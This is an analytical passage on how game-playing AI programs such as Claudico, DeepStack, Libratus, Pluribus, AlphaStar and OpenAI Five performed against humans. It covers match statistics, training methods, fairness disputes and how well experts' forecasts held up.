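The margins below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand). In the two-player game, a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. The *p*-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the program were no better than its opponents.

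| Program | Date | Opponents | Hands | Program's margin | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | April–May 2015 | 4 two-player specialists | 80,000 | −92 | Significant at 90%, not at 95% |
| DeepStack | November–December 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +486 | More than 20 standard errors from zero |
| Libratus | January 2017 | 4 two-player specialists | 120,000 | +147 | *p* = 0.0002 |
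| Pluribus, one copy and five humans | 2019 | 13 professionals | 10,000 | +48 | *p* = 0.028 |
| Pluribus, five copies and one human | 2019 | 2 professionals | 10,000 | +32 | *p* = 0.014 |

Claudico and Libratus played duplicate matches, in which two humans in separate rooms played the same deals with the cards reversed. Good cards for the program at one table were therefore good cards for a human at the other. The DeepStack and Pluribus teams used a statistical method called AIVAT, which estimates how much each dealt card and each random choice by the program changed the expected result, then subtracts these effects of luck from the score. Moravčík and colleagues found that AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of DeepStack's results by 85%, which made each hand as informative as about 44 ordinary ones (1 ÷ 0.15²).

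### Claudico's misread bets

Before its match against professionals, Claudico's three developers had tested it only against other programs. One of them, Sam Ganzfried, wrote that they "really had no idea what to expect" from humans (Ganzfried, 2015, *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*). Claudico played Dong Kim, Bjorn Li, Jason Les and Doug Polk, whom several players ranked first in the world at the two-player game.

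The program's greatest weakness was rounding. When an opponent bet an amount that the simplified game did not include, Claudico treated it as one of the two nearest sizes, chosen at random. If *x* is the bet as a fraction of the pot, and *A* and *B* are the nearest sizes below and above it, the chance of rounding down was

(*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*))

If an opponent bets 100 into a pot of 500, *x* is 0.2, and the nearest sizes are no bet and a quarter of the pot. The chance that Claudico would round down is (0.05 × 1) / (0.25 × 1.2), or one in six. If it did, it would carry on as if its opponent had not bet. In one hand, it had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips but acted as though it had put in 7,000. It folded, although it needed only about a 25% chance of winning to justify a call and had about 33% against its opponent's cards.

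The humans looked for such errors and exploited them. Brown later told Card Player that the team had not realized how much of the humans' margin came from exploiting weaknesses, such as by raising whenever Claudico opened by only matching the big blind. The margin of 92 mbb/hand is therefore a poor measure of how much a program without those weaknesses would have needed to improve.

The margin was also close to the smallest detectable in 80,000 hands. The result's significance level implies a standard error of about 50 mbb/hand. With 120,000 hands, the standard error would have been about 41 mbb/hand, and the same margin would have passed the usual 95% test.

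### DeepStack's uneven opposition

DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, solved a small part of the game again at each decision instead of storing a complete strategy. It looked only a few actions ahead. Beyond that, a neural network estimated how much each possible private hand was worth, given the cards each player was likely to hold. The team had trained its networks on about 11 million randomly generated poker situations. DeepStack worked with the actual size of the pot, which avoided Claudico's rounding problem. It needed less than five seconds per decision on one graphics processor.

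The team recruited self-described professionals as opponents through the International Federation of Poker. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, and only the top three finishers won prizes, the largest of which was 5,000 Canadian dollars. Players who fell behind had little reason to continue, and 22 of the 33 did not finish.

The eleven players who finished lost 394 mbb/hand. For the overall figure to be 486, those who dropped out must have lost about 740, nearly as much as if they had folded every hand. DeepStack beat ten of the eleven finishers by a statistically significant margin. The best finisher lost an estimated 70 mbb/hand, which could have been chance. The match shows beyond reasonable doubt that DeepStack was better than most of these players, but it is weak evidence about how DeepStack compared with the world's best. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up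 no-limit poker*, point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialize in the two-player game. Brown and Sandholm had a rival program to promote, but the dropouts' losses support their point.

Whether DeepStack or Libratus beat professionals first depends on which professionals count. The order hardly matters for judging forecasts, because the matches ended only seven weeks apart.

### What Libratus added

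Libratus also began with a simplified game solved in advance, which its developers called the blueprint. The blueprint was very detailed for the first two of the four betting rounds and coarse for the last two. In the final round, it sorted 2.4 billion possible card combinations into 1.25 million groups.

From the third round on, Libratus used the blueprint only to estimate what hands were worth. During play, it built and solved a more detailed version of the rest of the hand, without grouping any cards. When an opponent bet an unexpected amount, it solved the rest of the hand again with that exact bet included. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) calls this the key breakthrough behind the program's superhuman play.

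Solving the end of a hand separately is risky, because the best play there depends on what the player would have done in situations that never arose. Earlier programs assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point, and an opponent could exploit this by playing differently. Libratus mostly solved a modified problem in which the opponent, with each hand they might hold, could either play on or leave with that hand's value under the blueprint. A new strategy would score badly if it gave the opponent more than this value, so the program looked for a strategy that avoided doing so.

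Brown and Sandholm tested this on small poker games in which they could compute exactly how much a strategy would lose to a perfect opponent. In one game, the older method increased that loss from 41 to 397 mbb/hand, while the new one reduced it to 10. In another test, rounding an unexpected bet led to a loss of 1,465 mbb/hand, and solving again after the bet reduced it to 119.

The third addition ran at night. Libratus still rounded bets early in a hand, so after each day's play it looked for the first-round bet sizes that its opponents used often and that were far from any in the blueprint. It picked three and computed proper responses to them by morning. It was only repairing its own strategy, though several of the players suspected that it was adapting to their individual styles.

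Solving endgames during play made the largest measured difference to Libratus's performance. Its blueprint strategy alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the best program of 2016, by 8 ± 15 mbb/hand. With the endgame solver, Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28 mbb/hand. No similar test exists for the overnight repairs.

### What people expected of Libratus

On the opening day, 11 January 2017, Sandholm said that betting sites were offering between 4-to-1 and 5-to-1 against Libratus (Spice, 2017, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI*). Darrow (2017), in *In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning*, gave the same odds in *Fortune*. At 4-to-1, a one-dollar bet wins four dollars, so it breaks even if Libratus wins one time in five:

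1 / (4 + 1) = 20%

1 / (5 + 1) ≈ 17%

Bookmakers build in a profit, so their own estimates were probably a little lower. As forecasts, 20% and 17% get Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.69, much worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

The bookmakers' odds may have been reasonable even though Libratus won. Suppose the right probability of a win, given what the public knew, was either the bookmakers' 20% or 60%. A win was three times as likely if it was 60%, so someone who had been 75% sure the bookmakers were right should have been 50% sure after the match. It would take many such matches to tell whether bettors routinely underrate programs.

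Polk's prediction is harder to score because he gave no probability. He watched the early hands online, thought the game looked even and expected the humans to win again. He said the program would have needed to improve substantially, and that enough improvement to beat the humans was "just not that likely" (Aupperlee, 2017, *Rematch of brains vs. poker bots under way at Rivers Casino*). Like Lee Sedol before the AlphaGo match, Polk judged a new version largely by an old one. He had better grounds than Lee, though, because he had played Claudico for 20,000 hands and recognized some of its strategies in Libratus. The programs' result against specialists went from −92 to +147 mbb/hand in 20 months, although only Les and Kim played in both matches.

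Les was more cautious and said "I don't know what to expect". He compared Libratus to someone who had practised alone in Antarctica for years. He told Motherboard that he planned to find any weakness and exploit it as hard as possible, which had worked against Claudico.

Sandholm was not confident either, at least in hindsight. In the *Tuomas Sandholm* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled giving Libratus "about a 50 50 shot". Carnegie Mellon University had said in a press release before the match that he was feeling good about its chances. Both accounts could be true if even odds seemed good to him after Claudico's defeat, but he recalled the 50% figure after the win, so it deserves less weight than a figure published beforehand.

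The developers, unlike the bettors, knew that Libratus had beaten Claudico by 100 to 120 mbb/hand. The humans had beaten Claudico by 92 while trying to exploit its weaknesses, whereas Libratus had won without targeting them. This suggested that Libratus was at least as strong as the specialists, unless it had weaknesses of its own.

Outsiders could have looked at earlier rematches. Ganzfried mentions two programs that lost to leading humans and came back improved. Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won in 1997. Polaris, which played hold'em with fixed bet sizes, lost to professionals in 2007 and beat a different group in 2008. Two cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and developers may ask for a rematch only when they like their chances. But both cases suggest that 20% was too low, as does the DeepStack paper, which appeared in the week the match began.

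### The players' confidence after day six

Libratus led from the start, but the humans had a good sixth day and came within $50,000 of it. "We were feeling really confident!" Les said afterwards in *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros*.

The score gave them little reason for confidence. The final *p*-value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/hand over 120,000 hands. At the planned 6,000 hands a day, the players had finished about 36,000, for which the standard error is

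40 × √(120,000 / 36,000) ≈ 73 mbb/hand

Libratus led by $50,000, or 14 mbb/hand with a big blind of $100. The humans could have been much better or much worse players than Libratus.

That night they decided to re-raise with nearly every hand, using a bet size they thought Libratus handled badly. The plan failed, which they blamed partly on bad luck. Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead, so it won about 204 mbb/hand over the remaining 84,000 hands.

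Luck alone would produce a change from 14 to 204 only about 3% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence for a real change, because day six stands out only because it was the humans' best moment. The overnight repairs and the players' exhaustion may both have helped. Kim admitted to playing badly and making big mistakes near the end. The players also lacked the statistics displays they normally use online, which Daniel McAulay said cost them a lot of money.

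The four professionals' pay was another weakness of the design. Each received at least $20,000, and they shared another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. This rewarded them for beating one another, whether or not they beat Libratus. They still studied the hands together every night, and Libratus beat each of them individually. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that the *p*-value is based on treating hands as independent, although both sides adapted during the match. The margin is large enough that this hardly matters.

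### Pluribus and six-player poker

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player picks a spot from a different equilibrium, the spots will probably not be evenly spaced. Pluribus used regret minimization anyway, and the only test of its strategy was whether it won.

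Pluribus also searched during play. Solving to the end of the hand, as Libratus did, takes too long with six players, so Pluribus looked a limited distance ahead. It assumed that each player would then follow either its blueprint strategy or one of three variants, which leaned towards folding, calling or raising. Computing the blueprint took 12,400 core hours, which would cost about $144 at cloud prices, compared with about 15 million core hours for Libratus.

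The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. In the games with five humans, Pluribus won 48 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25. The team used a one-tailed test, which accounts only for luck in the program's favour. Under the two-tailed test the DeepStack team used, the result just misses significance at the 95% level. The result from the games with five copies of Pluribus and one human is significant under either test. Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that Pluribus won by luck alone, but the size of its advantage remains uncertain.

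Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that Pluribus won at a lower rate than Libratus or DeepStack. Win rates should be lower with six players, however, because each player pays the forced bets less often. A player who folds every hand loses 250 mbb/hand at a six-player table and 750 at a two-player table. Pluribus's win rate was 19% of the six-player figure, and Libratus's was 20% of the two-player figure.

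### The distance to the World Series of Poker

In 2016 the median machine learning researcher expected that within three years a program would play well enough to win the World Series of Poker. None of these matches was a tournament, and the two-player matches left out most of what makes tournaments different. Claudico, DeepStack and Libratus started every hand with 200 big blinds, regardless of earlier results. This made each hand a separate sample of the same game, which made the results easier to analyze statistically, and the programs only had to learn to play with one starting stack size.

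In a tournament, chips carry over from hand to hand and players who lose them all are out. Winning as many chips as possible is then no longer the right aim. Say three players with equal stacks remain, the prizes are $50, $30 and $20, and a player's chance of winning is proportional to their chips. Each can expect $33.33. One of them now gets the chance to bet everything against one opponent on a fair coin flip. Losing means third place and $20. Winning gives them two-thirds of the chips, worth

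2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 30 ≈ $43.33

The average of the two is $31.67, so a bet that is fair in chips loses an average of $1.67. Libratus's strategy did not account for this.

Libratus's result therefore fell short of what the survey asked about. Pluribus later took the step that researchers considered hardest, going from two players to six. The remaining differences look more like extra work than a new problem. The commercial program GTO Wizard AI already handles different stack sizes and tournament formats, according to its developers (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026, *GTO Wizard Benchmark*).

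### How language models play

All these programs were built to play games. General language models are trained on a great deal of text about poker but usually play without any special training, and until 2026 there were few good tests of how well they play. Some tests are too small to be useful. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), each model played 100 hands against Slumbot, which won the last computer poker championship, in 2018. GPT-5-mini won 2,355 mbb/hand, 16 times Libratus's margin over the specialists, while the larger GPT-5 lost 730. Over 100 hands, even with duplicate deals as in the Libratus match, the standard error would be about 1,400 mbb/hand.

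Provost and colleagues ran a much better test. Each model played 5,000 two-player hands against GTO Wizard AI, with stacks reset every hand and AIVAT used to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb/hand, about twice what a player would lose by always folding (646). The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 160. It still misread its own cards about 2% of the time, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. It also varied its play too little, so its bets revealed what it held. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it did not exploit this, and a good human might win more from these models than it did.

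*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that by May 2026, GPT-5.5 lost to the same program by 132 ± 25 mbb/hand when playing without help, and by 57 ± 21 when given detailed written advice from expert players, chosen to fit each situation. Slumbot, a champion program from eight years earlier, had lost to this opponent by 194 ± 41, so the general model with expert advice did better.

Neither paper reports human scores against GTO Wizard AI, so it is unclear how these models compare with professionals. GPT-5.5's unaided loss is close to the 147 mbb/hand that four specialists lost to Libratus, but GPT-5.5 played GTO Wizard AI, and Libratus repaired its weaknesses overnight during the match.

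## StarCraft: early bots, AlphaStar and the conditions of play

A poker program can stop and calculate before each bet, whereas StarCraft is played in real time. The bots of 2016 were easily fast enough, but they played badly.

### What researchers and players expected

In March 2016, while AlphaGo was playing Lee Sedol, Kim Kyung-joong, a computer engineer at Sejong University in Seoul, said that a similar result in StarCraft was several years away. His team had built one of the stronger StarCraft bots. Tyson (2016) summarizes his reasons in *Starcraft AI needs several more years work to beat best humans*. Bots could control units about 100 times faster than people, but they planned poorly and did not improvise. A bot could handle a group of infantry well and still lose to a better mix of units or a surprise attack on its base.

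Others in Korea thought deception would protect human players. Slashdot's *AIs vs Humans* quotes an official of the Korea e-Sports Association who expected a program to find it hard "to bluff or to trick a human player". David Churchill, a computer scientist who ran the oldest bot competition, disagreed, saying a program would show strength if it found this was the only way to win. Kotaku Australia reported that the retired star Lee Young Ho also suggested he could beat AlphaGo at StarCraft.

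In 2017 MIT Technology Review asked two leading players how they would do against a program comparable to AlphaGo. Byun Hyun Woo, the 24-year-old who had won the 2016 StarCraft II world championship, did not think AI could beat a professional, "at least not in my lifetime". Lee Jaedong, who had recently retired, was less sure, because a machine never tires and can act much faster than a person. Churchill estimated that it would take five to ten years, but added that most Go experts would have given the same answer a month before AlphaGo appeared. That August, DeepMind released its StarCraft II research tools, and Churchill guessed five years in WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* (2017), repeating his warning about Go.

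The bots' results gave him little reason to expect anything sooner. On 31 October 2017 Song Byung-gu, a former world champion, played four of them at the original StarCraft in Seoul and beat all four in less than 30 minutes, as Lee Min-hyung reported in *AI still has long way to go*. One bot reached 19,000 actions a minute, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft*, so speed alone was not enough. Kim, who led the team behind another of the bots, said it followed scripts and could not learn. Song thought that if Google, Facebook and others put more people on the problem, humans might lose in "less than three to four years".

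In January 2017, Miles Brundage published a forecast giving a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. He thought that reinforcement learning with neural networks, better hardware and more researchers might be enough, but that the problem might instead need breakthroughs that were much further off. He admitted that he chose the date partly because it made the prediction more interesting.

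Brundage also gave a 60% chance that one of the top three bots in the 2017 competition would use deep learning (neural networks with many layers). The best such bot came fourth, according to his *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). The public competitions therefore gave little sign that AlphaStar was coming, much as the stalled ratings of Go programs had given little sign of AlphaGo.

Even DeepMind's researchers were cautious in public. According to the timeline in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), the project's co-leader, Oriol Vinyals, did not know in March 2018 whether the program could beat the best humans. When asked on 3 November whether people could play against it that day, he replied that it was "still a bit early in the research". The program beat its first professional less than six weeks later.

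### How AlphaStar learned

DeepMind called the program AlphaStar. A neural network chose each action directly from what the program had observed so far in the game. Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaStar did not search ahead.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar's final version was trained. The network first learned to predict human players' actions in 971,000 recorded games, all by players in the top 22%. It also received a summary of each player's strategy, including the first 20 units and buildings, so it learned to follow many openings. With imitation alone, it was rated above 84% of ranked players.

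AlphaStar then improved by reinforcement learning, but trial and error works poorly for discovering new strategies in StarCraft. An agent (one trained copy of the program) that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it cannot control them yet. It would need to get thousands of actions right before the change improved its results. The team therefore rewarded agents for following openings from human games and penalized them for straying too far from the imitation network's choices.

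Plain self-play has another problem, because StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, an early attack might beat investing in the economy, which might beat heavy defence, which might beat the early attack. An agent that trains only against its latest version may learn to attack early, then defend, then invest, then attack early again, beating its previous version each time without improving overall.

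One remedy, fictitious self-play, is to train against all earlier versions equally. The resulting mixture of strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, as the average strategy does in regret minimization. But the agent then spends many games on opponents it already beats nearly every time. AlphaStar's training favoured harder opponents by giving each one the weight

(1 − *x*)^*p*

where *x* is the agent's chance of beating that opponent, and *p* sets how strongly to favour the hard ones. Suppose *p* is 1 and the agent beats three earlier versions 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so it plays 7% of these games against the first, 36% against the second and 57% against the third.

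Earlier versions of an agent may all share a weakness that none of them can exploit, so DeepMind trained a league of agents with different aims. The three main agents, one for each of the game's races (Protoss, Terran and Zerg), tried to beat everyone. Three "main exploiters" trained only to beat the main agents. When one could beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league kept a frozen copy of it as a future opponent. The exploiter then restarted from the imitation network to look for another weakness. Six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. The exploiters' purpose was to expose flaws for the main agents to fix, so they did not have to be good all-round players.

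The team tested what each part contributed in shorter training runs on one map, with only Protoss against Protoss matches. The ratings below use a scale on which a bot that never acts scores zero.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for straying from the imitation network | 1,400 |
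| The same, plus human openings to follow | 1,540 |
| The same, plus main exploiters | 1,693 |
| The same, plus league exploiters | 1,824 |

Without human games, the program was weaker than the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, which scored 418. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation, and using human games to guide it added another 520. The exploiters added 284, a lead that corresponds to winning about two games in three under the paper's rating formula, in which a point means less than in chess. Human data therefore mattered more than the exploiters in this test, although a much longer run without human games might have done better.

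The test of self-play also shows why a single rating can mislead. Agents that trained only against their latest versions were rated 1,519, nearly as high as the 1,540 of agents that also played older ones, but they lost the ability to beat some of their old opponents. Their lowest win rate against any of their past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other group.

### Ten wins and a loss

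An earlier version of AlphaStar played the first matches in private. On 12 December 2018 it beat Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, by five games to none. After another week of training, it beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score on 19 December. DeepMind announced both results on 24 January 2019.

The match against MaNa is better evidence of professional-level play than the one against TLO, because MaNa specialized in Protoss, while TLO normally played Zerg but had to play Protoss. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, puts MaNa at about 13th in the 2018 world championship standings. AlphaStar won all five games against him, which would happen only 3% of the time (1/32) if they were equally strong. AlphaStar was therefore probably stronger under the match conditions, but those conditions helped it in several ways.

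All ten games used the same map, and both sides always played Protoss. The agents had trained only for this setting, according to DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (2019). The two professionals also faced a different agent in every game, so a weakness they found in one might not exist in the next. In an ordinary match, by contrast, a player can use what went wrong in the first game to win the second.

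AlphaStar could also see details of all visible units across the whole map at once, without moving the camera. Enemy units that none of its own could see remained hidden. A human sees only one part of the map closely at a time, and looking elsewhere takes time and attention. Korzekwa thought this advantage was probably significant, because AlphaStar fought well in several places at once.

DeepMind addressed this with a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa played it live on the day of the announcement. He won by exploiting the agent's obvious failure to manage its units sensibly. This was only one game, and the agent had trained for only seven days, half as long as those that had beaten him. In DeepMind's internal games, the December agents with about seven days of training had lost 94% of the time to those that later beat MaNa. Korzekwa thought the camera and the short training were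 the most likely causes of the loss, but he could not rule out that the earlier agents had the same flaw and MaNa needed a sixth game to find it.

### The dispute over speed

The most heated argument was about how fast AlphaStar acted. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. These averages are misleading because, according to a note DeepMind added five days after the announcement, keys that rapidly repeat a command had inflated TLO's figure, and AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

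Korzekwa examined what the players were doing in their fastest five-second periods. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions a minute and MaNa at 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between groups of units and buildings without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where it gave many units separate and precise commands.

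Korzekwa then looked at 15 games between professionals. In battle, they usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, and he could not confirm any case above about 450 once he allowed for unnecessary clicks and commands unrelated to the fighting. One player won without exceeding 215. AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa is not an expert player, and he judged by eye which periods counted as battle. The gap is large enough that AlphaStar's speed probably affected the results, but his figures can't show how many games it would have won without that speed.

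AlphaStar had a speed limit, but it was loose over short periods. Vinyals explained after the announcement that the program could perform up to 600 actions a minute over five seconds, but only 300 over a full minute. It could therefore act slowly while building its base and use the spare actions in a fight. DeepMind had based these limits on human statistics, which include many clicks that achieve nothing.

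The writer Aleksi Pietikäinen had a theory, summarized by Boing Boing, about why the limit on AlphaStar's actions was so loose. He suspected that the program had copied the human habit of unnecessary clicking and could not unlearn it. In his account, AlphaStar would have wasted the actions it needed to fight under a strict limit, so DeepMind had to allow more, and the program then learned to use the extra actions for superhuman control.

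Later experiments suggest that AlphaStar did not need a loose limit. When Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under different limits, halving the final version's limit lowered the rating only from 1,540 to 1,536. Removing the limit lowered it to 1,392, possibly because the agents concentrated on controlling units and learned fewer strategies. But these ratings come from games against other programs after short training runs, and the final version may have had less of the clicking habit than the version that played MaNa. The experiments show that agents could learn well under a tight limit, but they do not show that the December agents would have beaten MaNa under one.

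### Playing on the public ladder

In July 2019 DeepMind began testing AlphaStar on Battle.net, the online service where people play rated games of StarCraft II. Its opponents had opted in to matches that might be against the program, but were not told when they were playing it. The new conditions removed most of the advantages that critics had complained about.

| Condition | December 2018 | Final version, 2019 |
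|---|---|---|
| Maps | One | Four |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | Each of the three, against all three |
| View | Whole map | Mostly one screen at a time |
| Speed limit | Up to 600 actions a minute over five seconds | 22 actions per five seconds |
| Information | Data from the game | Data from the game |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Players matched by rating |

The two speed limits may use slightly different definitions of an action. In the final version, one of the 22 actions could include selecting units, giving an order and choosing a target, which the game may count as three actions. Moving the camera also counted as one of the 22. The fastest bursts Korzekwa saw in recordings of suspected AlphaStar games reached about 380 actions a minute by the game's count, and they occurred outside battle.

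AlphaStar still received lists of units and their properties instead of a picture, so it never had to recognize anything on a screen. It also did not use a mouse, and could select any set of units precisely. TLO said AlphaStar's control no longer felt superhuman and the games felt "very fair". He had advised the team on the limits and co-authored the study, so his approval is not independent, but he had also lost to the earlier version and could compare the two.

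The final version won 61 of its 90 games.

| AlphaStar's race | Wins in 30 games | Rating | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the highest league. The European server had about 90,000 ranked players, so roughly 60 were rated above the Protoss agent and 220 above the Zerg agent. Many of the world's best players were not ranked there, because South Korea has long been the strongest country in StarCraft.

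TLO's rating provides a useful comparison. From his 200 most recent games, Vinyals and colleagues estimated it at 6,334. In Blizzard's rating model, a player's chance of winning is approximately Φ(*d*/568), where *d* is the player's lead in rating points and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the Protoss agent against TLO, this gives

Φ((6,275 − 6,334) / 568) ≈ Φ(−0.10) ≈ 0.46

The same calculation gives the Terran agent a 31% chance and the Zerg agent 19%. Under fairer conditions, AlphaStar was therefore at best about as strong as TLO, although an earlier version had beaten him 5–0 when he played his weaker race. DeepMind had internally rated the camera version that lost to MaNa above 7,000, which suggests that games between agents overstated how well the agents would do against people.

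The ladder games also gave opponents little chance to prepare. During an earlier round of testing, some players identified AlphaStar's three accounts because all had played the same number of games, so DeepMind started using more accounts to hide it. Korzekwa watched recordings in which AlphaStar blocked itself into its own base or kept using a plan that was failing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not measure how well people could exploit such weaknesses over repeated games. MaNa wrote in DeepMind's second post titled *AlphaStar* (2019) that "as a pro, I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

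### Beating a professional and beating the best

If the test is an AI beating any professional, the forecasts made in 2016 and 2017 were either accurate or predicted too late a date. Kim said "several years", and it took two years and nine months. Song allowed three to four years if large companies joined in, and it took less than 14 months. Churchill's guess of five years was more than three and a half years too long. Byun's prediction that it would not happen in his lifetime failed within two years.

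Brundage's forecast came true 19 days before its deadline. DeepMind kept the result secret until late January, so anyone scoring the forecast on New Year's Day would have marked it wrong. Because he gave it a 50% probability, its Brier score is 0.25 whether it is marked right or wrong. That score understates the forecast's usefulness, because Brundage treated a win within two years as a serious possibility while Churchill spoke of five to ten years.

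AlphaStar had not been able to beat the world's best player, according to Nature's report on the ladder study, reprinted as Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Churchill called it the strongest StarCraft program so far but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". In the same article, the AI researcher Jon Dodge called it essentially superhuman and said he had not expected this for another couple of years. Both descriptions are reasonable, since AlphaStar was better than nearly all players but not better than the very best.

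Churchill's forecasts were also less pessimistic by this stricter test. *MIT Technology Review* had asked him about players like Byun, a world champion, and MaNa was not at that level. Five years from August 2017 was August 2022, and in 2023 Scott Alexander still knew of no progress beyond AlphaStar's 2019 result.

Korzekwa's informal survey of friends and colleagues in early 2019 shows the same contrast. Of the 16 people who had had a date in mind for AlphaStar's level of play, eight had expected it around then, seven later and one earlier. They answered after the announcement, so some may have misremembered. Korzekwa also asked when a program would clearly beat the best humans using only the picture on the screen and acting at human speed. The median answer was two years, or early 2021, which was at least two years too early if Alexander was right.

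After the ladder study, DeepMind said it had completed the StarCraft II challenge, so it had less reason to pursue that goal. AlphaStar had risen from the top 0.5% of players after 27 days of league training to the top 0.15% after 44 days, so more training might have made it stronger. It is unclear whether more training would also have removed the weaknesses that a champion could prepare to exploit.

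## Dota 2: OpenAI Five and its restricted version of the game

The AI company OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, without any human games, whereas AlphaStar started from hundreds of thousands of them. OpenAI relied on an algorithm that its researchers had not expected to be enough.

### The belief that long games needed new methods

In a 45-minute game of Dota 2, an early decision may bring a benefit only near the end. In a June post, OpenAI (2018) wrote that reinforcement learning researchers, "including ourselves", had generally believed that such long games would require fundamentally new advances. It gave the example of hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a program chooses a goal, such as destroying a tower, and another works out the individual moves. OpenAI Five had no such hierarchy, but it was already beating amateur teams.

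This belief had no date attached, so it can't be scored as a forecast. OpenAI also described it only after the program had started winning, when reporting low expectations made the result look more impressive. But outsiders were also struck by how simple the method was. In a comment on the post, gwern, who writes online about AI, called it "incredibly simple" and listed techniques it didn't use, including search, hierarchy and imitation of humans.

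### How OpenAI Five learned

Five copies of one neural network each played one hero. They all received nearly the same information, plus a signal showing which hero each controlled. They could not send one another messages.

OpenAI trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. Such methods have the program play, then make an action more likely if the reward that followed it was higher than the network had predicted. PPO limits how much a single update can change the probabilities of actions, so a run of lucky results is less likely to ruin a good strategy.

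The program was trained with a shaped reward, which counted winning but also added or subtracted points for things that players keep track of, such as wealth, kills and deaths. OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, because otherwise the two sides might have found ways to collect points together. In an experiment with an earlier one-against-one bot, rewarding only wins and losses made training about ten times slower, and the bot reached the level of semi-professionals but did not surpass it.

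A setting called "team spirit" controlled how much the heroes shared. If *s* is the setting, each hero's reward was

(1 − *s*) × own reward + *s* × team average

If one hero earns 10 points for a kill and its four teammates earn nothing, the team average is 2. With *s* at 0, the killer keeps all 10. At 0.5, it gets 6 and the others get 1 each. At 1, everyone gets 2, so no hero gains by taking a kill that a teammate could have made. OpenAI raised *s* from 0 to 1 during training, presumably because a beginner learns faster when its reward depends mostly on its own actions.

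How far ahead the program looked depended on the discount factor, γ. A reward that is *n* steps away counts for γ^*n* of its full value, and OpenAI Five took a step every 0.133 seconds. Berner and colleagues measure the effective horizon as 0.133 / (1 − γ) seconds. During the training run described in June 2018, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997:

0.133 / 0.002 ≈ 67 seconds

0.133 / 0.0003 ≈ 443 seconds, or 7.4 minutes

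*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a later discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, which corresponds to a horizon of 14 minutes. At the start of the game, a win 20,000 steps away still counted for only about 4% of its full value, since (1 − 1/6300)^20,000 ≈ 0.04.

The program did make use of these long horizons. When Berner and colleagues continued training a version that had a three-minute horizon with longer ones, it won more often, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. So the researchers had been wrong to think that planning over several minutes required a hierarchy. But shaped rewards made up for much of the remaining time to the end of the game, and people who knew Dota had chosen those rewards, which gave the program some of what a learned hierarchy would have had to provide.

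### The one-against-one bot of 2017

OpenAI's first public success in Dota 2 was in a much smaller, one-on-one version of the game. In August 2017, its bot beat the well-known professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin at The International, the annual world championship. The bot could play only one of more than 100 heroes, and it reacted in 67 milliseconds, far faster than a person.

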